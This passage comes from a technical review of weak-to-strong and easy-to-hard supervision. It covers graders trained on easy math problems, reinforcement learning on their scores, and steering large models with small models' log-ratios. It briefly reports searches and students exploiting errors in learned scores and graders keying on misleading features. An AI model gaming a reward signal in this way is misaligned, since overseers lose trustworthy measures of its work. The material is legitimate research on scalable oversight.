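| A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7, 0.6 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting picks A, weighted voting picks B and best-of-*n* picks C. If the grader overrated the only solution for C, best-of-*n* fails, but weighted voting still picks B because two decent solutions support it.

One of Sun and colleagues' test problems shows the same thing on a larger scale. A robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to cross a hallway, and the task is to find the hallway's length in metres. The most common answer, with 139 votes, was 36, which comes from dividing 90 by 2.5 and ignoring the units. The correct answer, 10, had 99 votes. Weighted voting still chose 10, because its solutions had a total score of 23.7, against 11.3 for the solutions for 36. The correct solutions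 scored only 0.24 on average, but that was enough because the wrong ones scored even lower.

Weighted voting beat best-of-*n* in these experiments. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because their base model was weak for such hard problems, which made the grader more likely to score wrong solutions highly. With 1,024 samples per problem, the 34B writer and grader reached 52.5% accuracy on the test set. Majority voting with 256 samples from the same writer reached 46.0%, so most of the difference probably comes from the grader and some from the extra samples. The advantage over majority voting was larger on hard problems than on easy ones. A 7B grader could also improve the 34B writer's results, but the benefit was clearer when the grader was larger than the writer.

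The grader worked best on algebra and precalculus and worst on counting and probability. These differences within one benchmark are a reason to test a grader separately on each type of problem.

No grader can select an answer that the writer never produces, and a rare correct answer is easily outvoted. Yue and Qu measured this on 441 hard geometry problems with 16 solutions each. A single solution was right 24.2% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right for 68.9% of the problems. Weighted voting chose the right answer for only 38.0% of the problems and did especially badly when the right answer appeared only once or twice. Their grader was trained on both easy and hard problems, so there is no obvious reason to expect a grader trained only on easy problems to do better.

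### Training the writer on the grader's scores

Choosing among a thousand solutions takes a lot of compute, so Sun and colleagues also tried using reinforcement learning to train the 7B writer to produce solutions the grader scores highly. They used two main algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has the model write new solutions throughout training and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Iterative direct preference optimization (DPO) pairs a better and a worse solution to the same problem, trains the model to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one, then repeats the process with new solutions.

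The best overall result was 34.0%, up from 28.8%. The table breaks down the runs that started from MetaMath solutions, giving percent accuracy with one solution per problem.

| Training after fine-tuning | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| PPO, easy problems, answer key only | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| DPO, easy problems, answer key and grader | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
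| PPO, all problems, grader plus answer key for easy ones | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| DPO, all problems, grader plus answer key for easy ones | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |

Judging by the percentages, 238 of the test problems were easy and 262 were hard. The best runs therefore solved 23 more easy problems than before, but only 3 more hard ones. Nearly all the improvement came from problems people could have labelled anyway.

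The grader helped even less on the hard problems than this suggests. PPO with the answer key for easy problems and no grader solved 40 hard problems, and adding the grader and the hard questions raised this to 42. In the runs based on PRM800K, which has human step labels, the corresponding numbers were 37 and 39. Differences of two problems could easily be chance.

After DPO training on all problems, the model solved 11 fewer hard problems than before. The grader's mistakes can't fully explain this, because DPO with correct answers for the hard problems still scored only 12.2% on them. PPO with correct answers for every problem did slightly worse on hard problems than PPO on easy problems alone (13.4% against 15.3%). The 7B model seldom solved a hard problem, so it had few good solutions to learn from, however they were graded.

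A recovery ratio is meaningless here because the supposed upper bound is below the lower bound. Fine-tuning on solutions to all levels gave 13.7% on hard problems, while fine-tuning on easy solutions alone gave 14.9%. Sun and colleagues did not report such a ratio because models trained only on easy problems sometimes scored higher than those trained on all levels.

Sun and colleagues made limited use of the answers to hard problems during training. They decided when to stop each run based on its accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five difficulty levels, which may have inflated the results.

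These scores are now of historical interest because few MATH problems are still hard for a good model. By January 2025, a 7B Qwen model had reached 87.1% on MATH by majority vote among eight solutions (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*).

### Programming problems

Sun and colleagues repeated the selection experiment on APPS, a collection of programming problems at three difficulty levels. They trained Code Llama and an outcome grader on the introductory level only. They then evaluated on 300 interview problems and 100 competition problems, counting a program as correct only if it passed every hidden test.

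With the 34B models, the writer's single most likely program solved 18 of the interview problems and 1 of the competition problems. Choosing the program with the highest grader score out of 16 raised those counts to 32 and 3. At least one of the 16 programs was correct for 55 interview problems and 8 competition problems, so the grader picked a correct program for somewhat more than half of those interview problems and fewer than half of those competition problems.

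These numbers are small, but the interview result is more convincing than the gain from reinforcement learning on mathematics. A grader is also more useful for programs, because two correct programs rarely look alike and so a simple majority vote is not possible.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

The method depends on evaluation being easier than generation. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that it is easier because a model writing a solution has to keep a long chain of dependent steps coherent, whereas a checker can examine one step at a time.

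Recent evidence partly supports this. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that leading models of the time had written to recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking every step. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, but it could often tell whether a solution in the set was fully correct. Its balanced accuracy on that task (the average of its accuracy on correct and on flawed solutions) was 78%, where guessing would score 50%.

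But easy-to-hard generalization depends on a stronger claim, that a grader trained on easy problems can still judge hard ones. Results on the same benchmark are discouraging. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading process reward model, scored 78.3 at finding the first mistake on an older test, ProcessBench, but 37.3 on the olympiad solutions. Weaker graders marked nearly every step as correct. When such scores serve as rewards, wrong solutions are rewarded almost as much as right ones.

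The older score may also overstate the grader's ability. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) points out that ProcessBench uses problems that have been public for years, so a grader may rely on memorized solutions instead of checking the steps.

### Step labels without human labellers

Human step labels are expensive, and automatic ones seem to transfer less well to harder problems. The usual automatic method has a model finish the solution several times from a particular step. If the attempts reach the known answer, the step counts as correct. This requires an answer key, but nobody has to read the steps.

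Sun and colleagues found that adding outcome labels improved graders trained on human step labels but not those trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic step labels. They suspected that the automatic labels already contained the same information because they derive from final answers.

Zhang and colleagues compared the sources of labels more directly by training 7B graders and testing them on four sets of increasing difficulty. The graders had to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there was none. The scores combine accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, and are low if a grader does badly on either.

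| Source of step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| A 72B model judging each step | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Automatic, Zhang and colleagues | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Automatic, Math-Shepherd | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

Training on automatic labels produced the best grader for school mathematics but the worst for the olympiad sets, even though both automatically labeled datasets were larger than the human-labeled one. Anyone who chose a grader by testing it on easy problems would therefore have chosen the wrong one for hard problems.

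Zhang and colleagues explain that the automatic method measures the chance of reaching the right answer later, not whether the current step is correct. A model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one. On hard problems, models often fail even after correct steps, and the grader trained on the team's own automatic labels wrongly reported errors in nearly half of the correct Omni-MATH solutions. By contrast, the grader trained on Math-Shepherd's labels accepted 95% of the correct solutions but located the mistake in only 4% of the flawed ones.

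Even the grader trained on human labels located the mistake in only 30% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions, down from 53% on GSM8K. Its labels covered only MATH problems, so this decline gives a fair picture of how a grader performs on problems harder than those it was trained on.

A cheap remedy is to keep an automatically labelled solution only if a model judge places the first mistake at the same step as the automatic label. Zhang and colleagues discarded about 60% of their data this way and still trained a grader about as good as one trained on the judge's labels for all of it.

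However, better detection of mistakes doesn't guarantee better answers. When Zhang and colleagues used their initial graders to choose among eight solutions from the 7B Qwen model, none beat majority voting on average across seven benchmarks. Majority voting scored 66.2% and the graders between 64.4% and 65.5%, while picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have scored 74.7%. They used best-of-*n* rather than weighted voting, but the result shows that when the model writing the solutions is strong, using an imperfect grader can be worse than majority voting without one.

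### Answering hard questions after training on easy ones

A separate grader may not be necessary if a model that learns to answer easy questions can simply answer hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* tested this on school science, university-level science, trivia and word problems. Hase and colleagues either put about ten solved examples in the prompt or trained on 160 examples, then measured accuracy on hard questions only. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

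$$\mathrm{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{unsupervised}}{\text{hard} - \text{unsupervised}}$$

The three terms are the model's accuracies after supervision with easy examples, with hard examples and with none. If a model scores 50% without examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, its SGR is 8/10, or 80%. SGR measures improvement from the strong model's untrained score, as the measure of Uzunoğlu and colleagues does. Like PGR, it is unstable when its denominator is small.

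With Llama 2 70B, SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. Easy examples could work better than hard ones when the hard ones had noisier labels. On the university-level questions, training on easy data with 10% wrong labels worked better than training on hard data with 20% wrong labels.

Hase and colleagues interpret this as elicitation, since ten school questions can't teach university physics. The method may work less well when the examples are much easier than the test questions. With examples in the prompt, SGR on university questions was 74% using eighth-grade science examples and 57% using third-grade ones. Because the test questions were public, the models may also have seen some of the answers in pretraining.

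Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute the optimistic reading. They estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of models on six benchmarks, using a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's ability and $\beta$ is a question's difficulty. The model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when the two are equal, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. The researchers sorted each benchmark into ten levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine.

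Training on one difficulty level helped mainly on nearby levels. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, models trained on the easiest tenth of questions improved on other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly from about the middle of the difficulty scale. On some benchmarks, a large enough gap in difficulty between training and test questions made the model perform worse than without the training. The pattern held for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

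Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier studies relied on human ideas of difficulty, which often have little to do with what is hard for models. In MATH, for example, the number of reasoning steps was almost unrelated to their estimate of how hard a problem was for models. That objection has less force against Sun and colleagues, whose model scored 44% on the easy levels and 15% on the hard ones, so the official levels did separate easy from hard for that model. Kordi and colleagues' results make it unsafe to assume that a model trained to answer easy questions will do well on hard ones, but they didn't train graders, so whether a grader would generalize this way remains untested in their work.

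### Hard problems that need new skills

A problem can be hard because it is a longer version of an easy one, or because it requires an idea that no easy problem does. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separated these cases by generating mathematics problems from 40 templates and training Qwen models on the simpler ones with reinforcement learning.

Some tests used larger versions of a familiar task, such as counting rectangles inside a regular dodecagon after training on an octagon. Training noticeably improved performance on these tests, but the gains levelled off as the problems became more complex.

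Other tests combined two skills that the model had learned separately, and gains on these were limited. For example, after practising greatest common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, the model had to find the greatest common divisor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. These factor into (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so the answer is *x*² + 1.

The last group needed a different approach from the one used in training. In training, the model could count the words spelled from a few letters by listing cases. In the test, the words had length *n* and each of three letters was available *n* − 1 times. Listing cases no longer works, but only three of the 3ⁿ possible strings use a letter too often, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. Training led to little or no improvement on these problems.

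The OMEGA experiments rewarded correct answers and had no learned grader, so the failures were the writer's. They still matter for the grader, which can only choose among solutions that the writer produces. *QuestA* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning on easy problems can lower the chance that at least one of several samples is correct. A team that trains its writer hard on easy problems may therefore leave the grader with no correct solution to choose more often.

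*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) also found that models trained with reinforcement learning on easier levels did not generalize to harder ones, while models trained on harder levels could handle easy problems too. Sun and colleagues had found the reverse with their 2024 model, which did better on hard problems after training on easy ones, probably because it was too weak to earn many rewards on hard problems.

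The difficulty of the training questions seems to matter less when a capable teacher gives detailed feedback. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a student model learned from a teacher model's feedback on the student's own answers. Students that practised on school problems scored within two points of those that practised on very advanced ones. This is encouraging for training on easy questions, but training this way assumes a teacher that is competent at the task, which a weak supervisor by definition is not.

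### Graders that learn the wrong feature

A grader trained on easy examples may learn something other than correctness that happens to fit the labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with a very simple kind of grader, a linear classifier on a model's internal activations. They trained it on easy statements that one thing is larger than another, then applied it to harder material.

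The classifier worked well in one case, distinguishing safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones with Llama 3.1 70B. It ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 67% for the 8B version of the model and 50% for guessing.

Other cases went badly. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, most methods in the study lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When the easy-to-hard classifier judged whether political statements were factually correct, its scores followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts. It was also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics.

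These classifiers are much cruder than a fine-tuned reward model, and they judged each statement without reasoning about it first. But any grader is at risk if its easy training data lacks a misleading feature that is common in the hard data. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because the people who need the grader have no correct labels to check it against.

Testing a grader on the hardest problems people can still label, after keeping them out of its training, gives some warning of whether it will fail on harder ones. In MATH, for example, a team could train the grader on levels 1 and 2 and test it on level 3. If it did much worse on level 3, the team would have good reason not to trust it on level 5. A good result would be weaker evidence that the grader can be trusted, because the test can't reveal a required skill or a distraction that first appears in problems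 nobody can label.

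## Steering a large model's output with scores from small models

Weak-to-strong search uses scores from two small models, one tuned and one untuned, to choose which of a frozen large model's partial answers to continue. It can reuse existing small models, whereas an easy-to-hard grader needs labelled solutions and its own training run.

### How two language models make a grader

Preference tuning rewards a model for answers that people like, and usually penalizes it for drifting away from the model it started as, the reference model. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the goal is to find the model $\pi$ that maximizes

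$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, the KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best solution has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

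Tuning multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the log-ratio of the tuned and untuned models ranks the answers in the same order as the reward. Suppose the untuned model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The tuned model then gives them 73% and 27%. The log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62, which differ by 1, just as the rewards do. Anyone who has both models can therefore recover the ranking without seeing the reward.

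A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-ratio is a sum with one term per token:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

It isn't obvious that part of this sum means anything, since a promising start can lead to a bad answer. But for an optimally tuned model, each term measures how much the new token changed the prospects of the answer. Let $V(x,y')$ be the value of an unfinished answer $y'$, meaning the reward the tuned model can expect if it finishes the answer, minus the penalty for further drift. Multiplied by $\beta$, each term equals the value after the token minus the value before it. When the terms are added up, the values in between cancel:

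$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)} = V(x,y') - V(x)$$

All answers to a prompt start from the same $V(x)$, so the unfinished answer with the highest partial sum is the most promising. Zhou and colleagues can therefore discard weak answers before they are complete.

In practice the ranking is approximate. Training doesn't reach the optimum, and the value assumes that the tuned small model will finish the answer, but the large model finishes it instead.

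### Chunk-level beam search

The search has three settings: the number of partial answers to keep (*W*), the number of continuations to try for each (*K*), and the length of each continuation in tokens (*L*).

1. Start with *W* empty answers to the prompt.
2. Sample *K* continuations of *L* tokens for each partial answer from the frozen large model.
3. Compute the log-probability of each extended answer under both small models, and subtract the untuned model's figure from the tuned model's.
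4. Keep the *W* extended answers with the highest scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all the remaining answers are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

Here is one round with *W* = 2, *K* = 2 and invented numbers. The search has kept two partial answers, A and B, and the large model has written two continuations of each.

| Extended answer | Tuned model | Untuned model | Score |
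|---|---|---|---|
| A, continuation 1 | −41.0 | −42.5 | 1.5 |
| A, continuation 2 | −36.2 | −35.8 | −0.4 |
| B, continuation 1 | −44.1 | −46.3 | 2.2 |
| B, continuation 2 | −40.3 | −42.1 | 1.8 |

The search keeps both continuations of B and drops A. Both small models assign the highest probability to the second continuation of A, yet it has the lowest score. The subtraction removes what the two models have in common, such as ordinary fluency, and leaves the effect of the tuning.

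The large model writes every candidate, which keeps the output close to what it would normally write. More candidates and shorter chunks steer the output more strongly but take more compute.

### Best-of-*n* and emulated fine-tuning

Best-of-*n* can use the same score. It is equivalent to a search with *W* = 1, *K* = *n* and chunks as long as the whole answer, so it has to generate every answer in full, even one that starts badly.

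Emulated fine-tuning adds the small models' log-ratio to the large model's log-probability for each possible next token, then samples from the result. Suppose the large model gives "dull" a probability of 60% and "moving" 40%, and tuning halved the small model's probability of "dull" and doubled that of "moving". With a weight of 1 on the log-ratio, multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.3 and 0.8, which normalize to 27% and 73%.

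| Method | Access to the large model | Shared vocabulary | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | Complete samples | Not needed | Generating *n* answers |
| Weak-to-strong search | Samples that continue a given text | Not needed | Generating about *W* × *K* answers' worth of text |
| Emulated fine-tuning | Probability of every next token | Needed | Running three models at every token |

If the large and small models have different vocabularies, the search converts each continuation to plain text and splits it into the small models' tokens before scoring. It therefore works with a commercial model that provides only its output. But a commercial service may have to process the prompt and partial answer again for every new chunk, so Zhou and colleagues used longer chunks with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (100 tokens) than with the open models (30 tokens).

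In *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a drop from 5,600 to 2,400 tokens per second with the token-by-token method.

### Tests with a 124-million-parameter guide

Zhou and colleagues first used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to steer models with up to 8 billion. The tasks were continuing film reviews in a positive tone and summarizing Reddit posts. For each task, an automatic scorer, rather than human raters, labelled the preference data for tuning GPT-2 and later graded the steered output.

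On summaries, the search beat both best-of-16 and emulated fine-tuning by a wide margin, and it nearly matched fine-tuning the large models directly. Before steering, most of these large models were already better than the tuned GPT-2.

On film reviews, emulated fine-tuning did better wherever the vocabularies matched, provided the researchers picked the best of five settings for it. They suspect that a positive tone mostly requires replacing single words, such as "hate" with "love", while a good summary depends on longer passages. The best search settings fit this explanation. With 16 candidates per round, reviews were best when the search kept one partial answer, and summaries were best when it kept eight.

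The same scorer defined the goal and measured success, so these experiments show that a pair of tiny models can steer a large model towards a known target. They are weaker evidence about whether people would prefer the results. The scorer for summaries matched human preferences in only about 74% of validation comparisons.

### What a gain of four points means

AlpacaEval 2.0 is a harder test with 805 prompts, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges whether each answer is better than its own. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length. Zhou and colleagues used two existing pairs of 7B models as guides. The tuned models in these pairs, Zephyr and Tulu, had win rates of 13.2% and 9.5% on their own.

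| Large model | Unsteered | Zephyr, best-of-*n* | Zephyr, search | Tulu, best-of-*n* | Tulu, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 16.7% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 22.4% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 36.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 19.8% |

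Much of the benefit can come from picking the best of a few complete answers. With Zephyr as the guide, best-of-4 accounted for 2.2 of the 3.5 points gained by Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 3.6 of the 4.1 gained by gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. With Tulu, the search itself contributed more. Emulated fine-tuning, which the team could test only on the two Llama 2 models, either barely changed their win rates or lowered them.

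A win rate of about 35% on 805 prompts has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points, so a gain of 3.5 points would be modest evidence on its own. The consistency of the results is more convincing. The search beat both the unsteered model and best-of-*n* in all ten combinations, and its answers also scored higher on two separate reward models. Beam search without the small models' guidance brought no consistent improvement, so the small models must have contributed to the gain.

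A higher win rate means that GPT-4 Turbo picked the answers more often, not that they were more accurate. The performance gap recovered cannot be calculated, because Zhou and colleagues could not reproduce the small models' training on the large ones and so had no strong ceiling.

A larger search may not keep improving the answers, because it is more likely to find text that exploits errors in the score. Zhou and colleagues warn of this over-optimization but do not measure where it begins on AlpacaEval. One precaution is to raise the number of candidates gradually and have people compare a sample of the answers at each setting. If the score keeps rising but people's ratings don't, the search is too large.

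### Tasks with correct answers

Zhou and colleagues left open whether their method would help on tasks such as mathematics and code, where answers are right or wrong. Yang and colleagues partly answer this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with reinforcement learning, separately for mathematics, code and instruction following, and used its log-ratio to steer larger Qwen3 models token by token, as in emulated fine-tuning.

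In mathematics, steering raised the 4B model's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems from 13.6% to 33.0%, and the 14B model's from 25.9% to 41.1%. These base models had only been pretrained, so steering could draw out more unused ability than it could in a model already trained to reason.

On code, however, the steered 4B model at first did worse than its 1.7B guide. Yang and colleagues attribute this to tokens to which both small models give almost no probability. If the tuned model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the untuned model one in a billion, the ratio is 1,000, and steering strongly promotes a token that neither small model is likely to produce. When they ignored such increases unless at least one small model gave the token a reasonable probability, the steered model beat the guide. Chunk-level search should be less prone to the problem, since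 the large model has to sample a token before the small pair can score it, but Yang and colleagues did not test that method.

The researchers also found a way to avoid running three models permanently. They had the steered 4B model answer each training problem once, then fine-tuned the original model on the correct answers. The fine-tuned model reached 36.1% without guidance from the small models. Fine-tuning on correct answers from Qwen3-14B, a more capable model, gave only 33.1%, even though Qwen3-14B supplied more of them. A model may learn more easily from answers that are close to its own way of writing. However, selecting the correct answers requires an answer key, so this method would not work on problems that nobody can check.

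The guides also learned from tasks with automatic checks, as did the small models in most of the 2026 experiments below. The supervision in those experiments is weak because it comes from a small model. The experiments show that a developer can reuse the training of a small model, which takes little compute, but not that the small model can supervise work that is impossible to verify.

### Training the large model on the log-ratio

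In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues used the GPT-2 log-ratio as a reward for training larger models on film reviews. Training was faster when they gave the reward every few tokens instead of once at the end. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to mathematics in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*.

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. Normally the student learns to imitate the teacher, which hurts the student when the teacher is weaker. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, the student, R1-Distill-7B, initially solved 56.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and the 1.5B teacher solved 51.3%. After learning to imitate the teacher, the student solved about 50%.

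Direct on-policy distillation instead rewards each token by the log-ratio of the teacher after and before its reinforcement learning. A KL penalty keeps the student near its starting point. The teacher had improved from 28.5% to 51.3%, and the students learned from this change:

| Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% |

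The only student that started out weaker than the teacher gained the most. The gains of 6.4 and 5.1 points are better evidence that a teacher can improve a student that already outperforms it.

This method saves compute mostly by training the small model instead of the large one. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs took about 160 hours for a 1.5B model and 320 hours for a 7B model. Transferring the result to the 7B model added about four hours on eight GPUs. For the same number of steps, the transfer also produced a more accurate 7B model than training it directly.

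In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) add the log-ratio to the output of the student's original model, as emulated fine-tuning does, and train the student to match this combined teacher. Qwen3-8B's score on four mathematics competitions rose from 17.0% to 51.8%, compared with 46.5% when it imitated the small teacher directly. Its score on code rose from 57.6% to 60.9%.

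The teacher in that experiment was a 4B model that was weaker than the student only in size. After reinforcement learning, it scored 48.8% in mathematics, nearly three times the student's initial score. Most of the student's 35-point gain therefore brought it up to the teacher's level, and it finished 3 points higher. On code, the student finished slightly below the teacher's 61.5%.

The method can also use stronger teachers. In *On-Policy Delta Distillation*, Heo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report that using the difference between a teacher and its base model as the reward works better than ordinary imitation in mathematics, science and code.

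### When the log-ratio misleads

A pair of models can differ for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on log-ratios from different pairs. Before training, it averaged 18.4% on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| First model in the pair | Second model in the pair | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|
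| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B | +26.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B after supervised fine-tuning | Qwen3-4B | +18.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | +3.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | −1.0 points |

The difference between two small models' scores was a useful signal when one of them had been trained on the task, but it gave little or no signal when they differed only in size. Yu and colleagues had more success with a pair that differed only in size. Subtracting a 0.6B model's scores from a 4B model's raised their 8B student's mathematics result by 6 points, compared with 35 points for the pair with reinforcement learning.

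A pair that works for one student may fail for another. Qwen3 pairs whose first model had been trained with reinforcement learning improved every Qwen3 student that Wu and colleagues tested. The same pairs changed the scores of models from the older Qwen2.5 series by only −2.5 to +2.7 points. Replacing the untuned model in a pair with a Qwen2.5 model raised these students' scores by 2.3 to 6.7 points, although none reached 10% accuracy. The size of the difference between the models' output probabilities did not predict which transfers would work. Transfer also failed on code, where a Qwen3 pair lowered a Qwen2.5 student's score by 6.4 points.

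Even with a suitable pair, a rising reward doesn't guarantee a better student. Feng and colleagues found that the student can drift towards text to which both small models assign low probability, where the log-ratio is large but close to noise. Long answers increase this risk. Qwen3-1.7B scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 and 2025 after training on the first 2,000 tokens of its answers, but 45.6% after training on the first 6,000, even though the extra tokens had moved it further in the teacher's direction. The best KL penalty strength also varied between pairs.

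*Waypoint-OPD* (2026) adds a check that compares how the teacher changed in the first half of its training with how it changed in the second half. It reduces the reward where the two changes point in opposite directions. With 4B teachers and students of up to 30B parameters, it had the best average score in both mathematics and code among the distillation methods compared.

These dependencies make it worth testing a pair before training on it. Yang and colleagues steered a frozen student with four checkpoints of each teacher and compared the results with students trained by direct on-policy distillation. The steering test took little compute and broadly predicted which checkpoints would be useful, though it was clearly wrong about an early checkpoint of the code teacher. They also read the answers, and for instruction following they chose an earlier checkpoint because further training had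 made the teacher's answers short and repetitive in style even as its score rose.

### Letting correct answers set the direction

On-policy reverse distillation gives the small models less influence. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, train the large model with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an automatic checker marks its answers. At each token, the checker's verdict produces an update $g$, and the small pair's log-ratio supplies a direction $d$. The method enlarges the part of the update that lies along this direction:

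$$\tilde g = g + \lambda\,(d^{\top}g)\,d$$

If the update is (3, 4), the direction is (1, 0) and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the new update is (4.5, 4). An original update of (−3, 4) would become (−4.5, 4), so the method also strengthens movement away from the small model when the checker's update points that way. If the checker's update is zero, it stays zero, so the log-ratio changes how fast the student learns from correct answers but never replaces them.

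With a 4B teacher and an 8B student, the method averaged 51.9% in mathematics, compared with 39.4% for both ordinary reinforcement learning and imitation of the teacher. On four kinds of logic and text puzzle, it averaged 55.2%, compared with 41.8% for reinforcement learning. Each figure is an average of scores taken at five points during training, so it reflects how fast the student learned as well as its final score.

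Park and colleagues also ran the methods that learn from the log-ratio alone. The averages below cover AIME 2024 and two sets of puzzles.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Direct on-policy distillation | 37.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% |
| Yu and colleagues' constructed teacher | 49.2% |
| On-policy reverse distillation | 60.8% |

In Park and colleagues' comparison, direct on-policy distillation did worse than reinforcement learning without a teacher, contrary to Feng and colleagues' results. Park and colleagues used each method's published settings without retuning them, although Feng and colleagues had found that the best settings depend on the pair of models. The comparison may therefore understate what direct distillation can do, but it is a reason for caution about using the published settings unchanged.

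Reverse distillation fails when the student almost never succeeds, because there is no update to enlarge if every attempt at a problem earns the same reward. On one type of puzzle, a 1.7B student that rarely gave a valid answer stayed below 20% with reverse distillation but reached 40.5% by imitating a larger teacher.

The log-ratio can also pass a side effect of the teacher's training to the student. On a puzzle called Color Cube, the teacher's answers had become much shorter early in training. The student learned to give short answers at the expense of its reasoning, and its score stalled at 52.5%. When Park and colleagues replaced the untuned model with a teacher checkpoint saved after the answers had shortened, the student reached 89.5%.

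### Passing text instead of scores

A small model can also help a large one by writing part of the reasoning. *Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this without a log-ratio. During training, a small teacher takes turns with a frozen copy of itself to extend a chain of reasoning. The copy writes the final answer, and the teacher earns a reward if that answer is correct. After training, a large frozen model replaces the copy. The two models exchange only text, so they can come from different families.

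Working with a 1.7B teacher trained to collaborate made little difference to Qwen3-4B. Its accuracy went from 96.9% to 96.1% in mathematics and from 81.2% to 82.8% in logical reasoning, changes of one and two questions out of 128. A teacher trained with ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the mathematics score to 89.8%, so training the teacher to collaborate mattered.

Results were better on 96 puzzles from the public training set of ARC-AGI-2, with a much larger teacher, Inkling-Small. The larger Inkling model improved from 78.1% to 81.6% at its best settings. Kimi K2.6 gained 11.5 points, and Nemotron 3 Ultra gained between 5.2 and 17.7, depending on how long it reasoned. Some of the gain for Kimi and Nemotron may have come from the procedure, because the program stopped a model with a teacher at a reasoning limit and prompted it to answer, while a model working alone had to start its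 answer unprompted.

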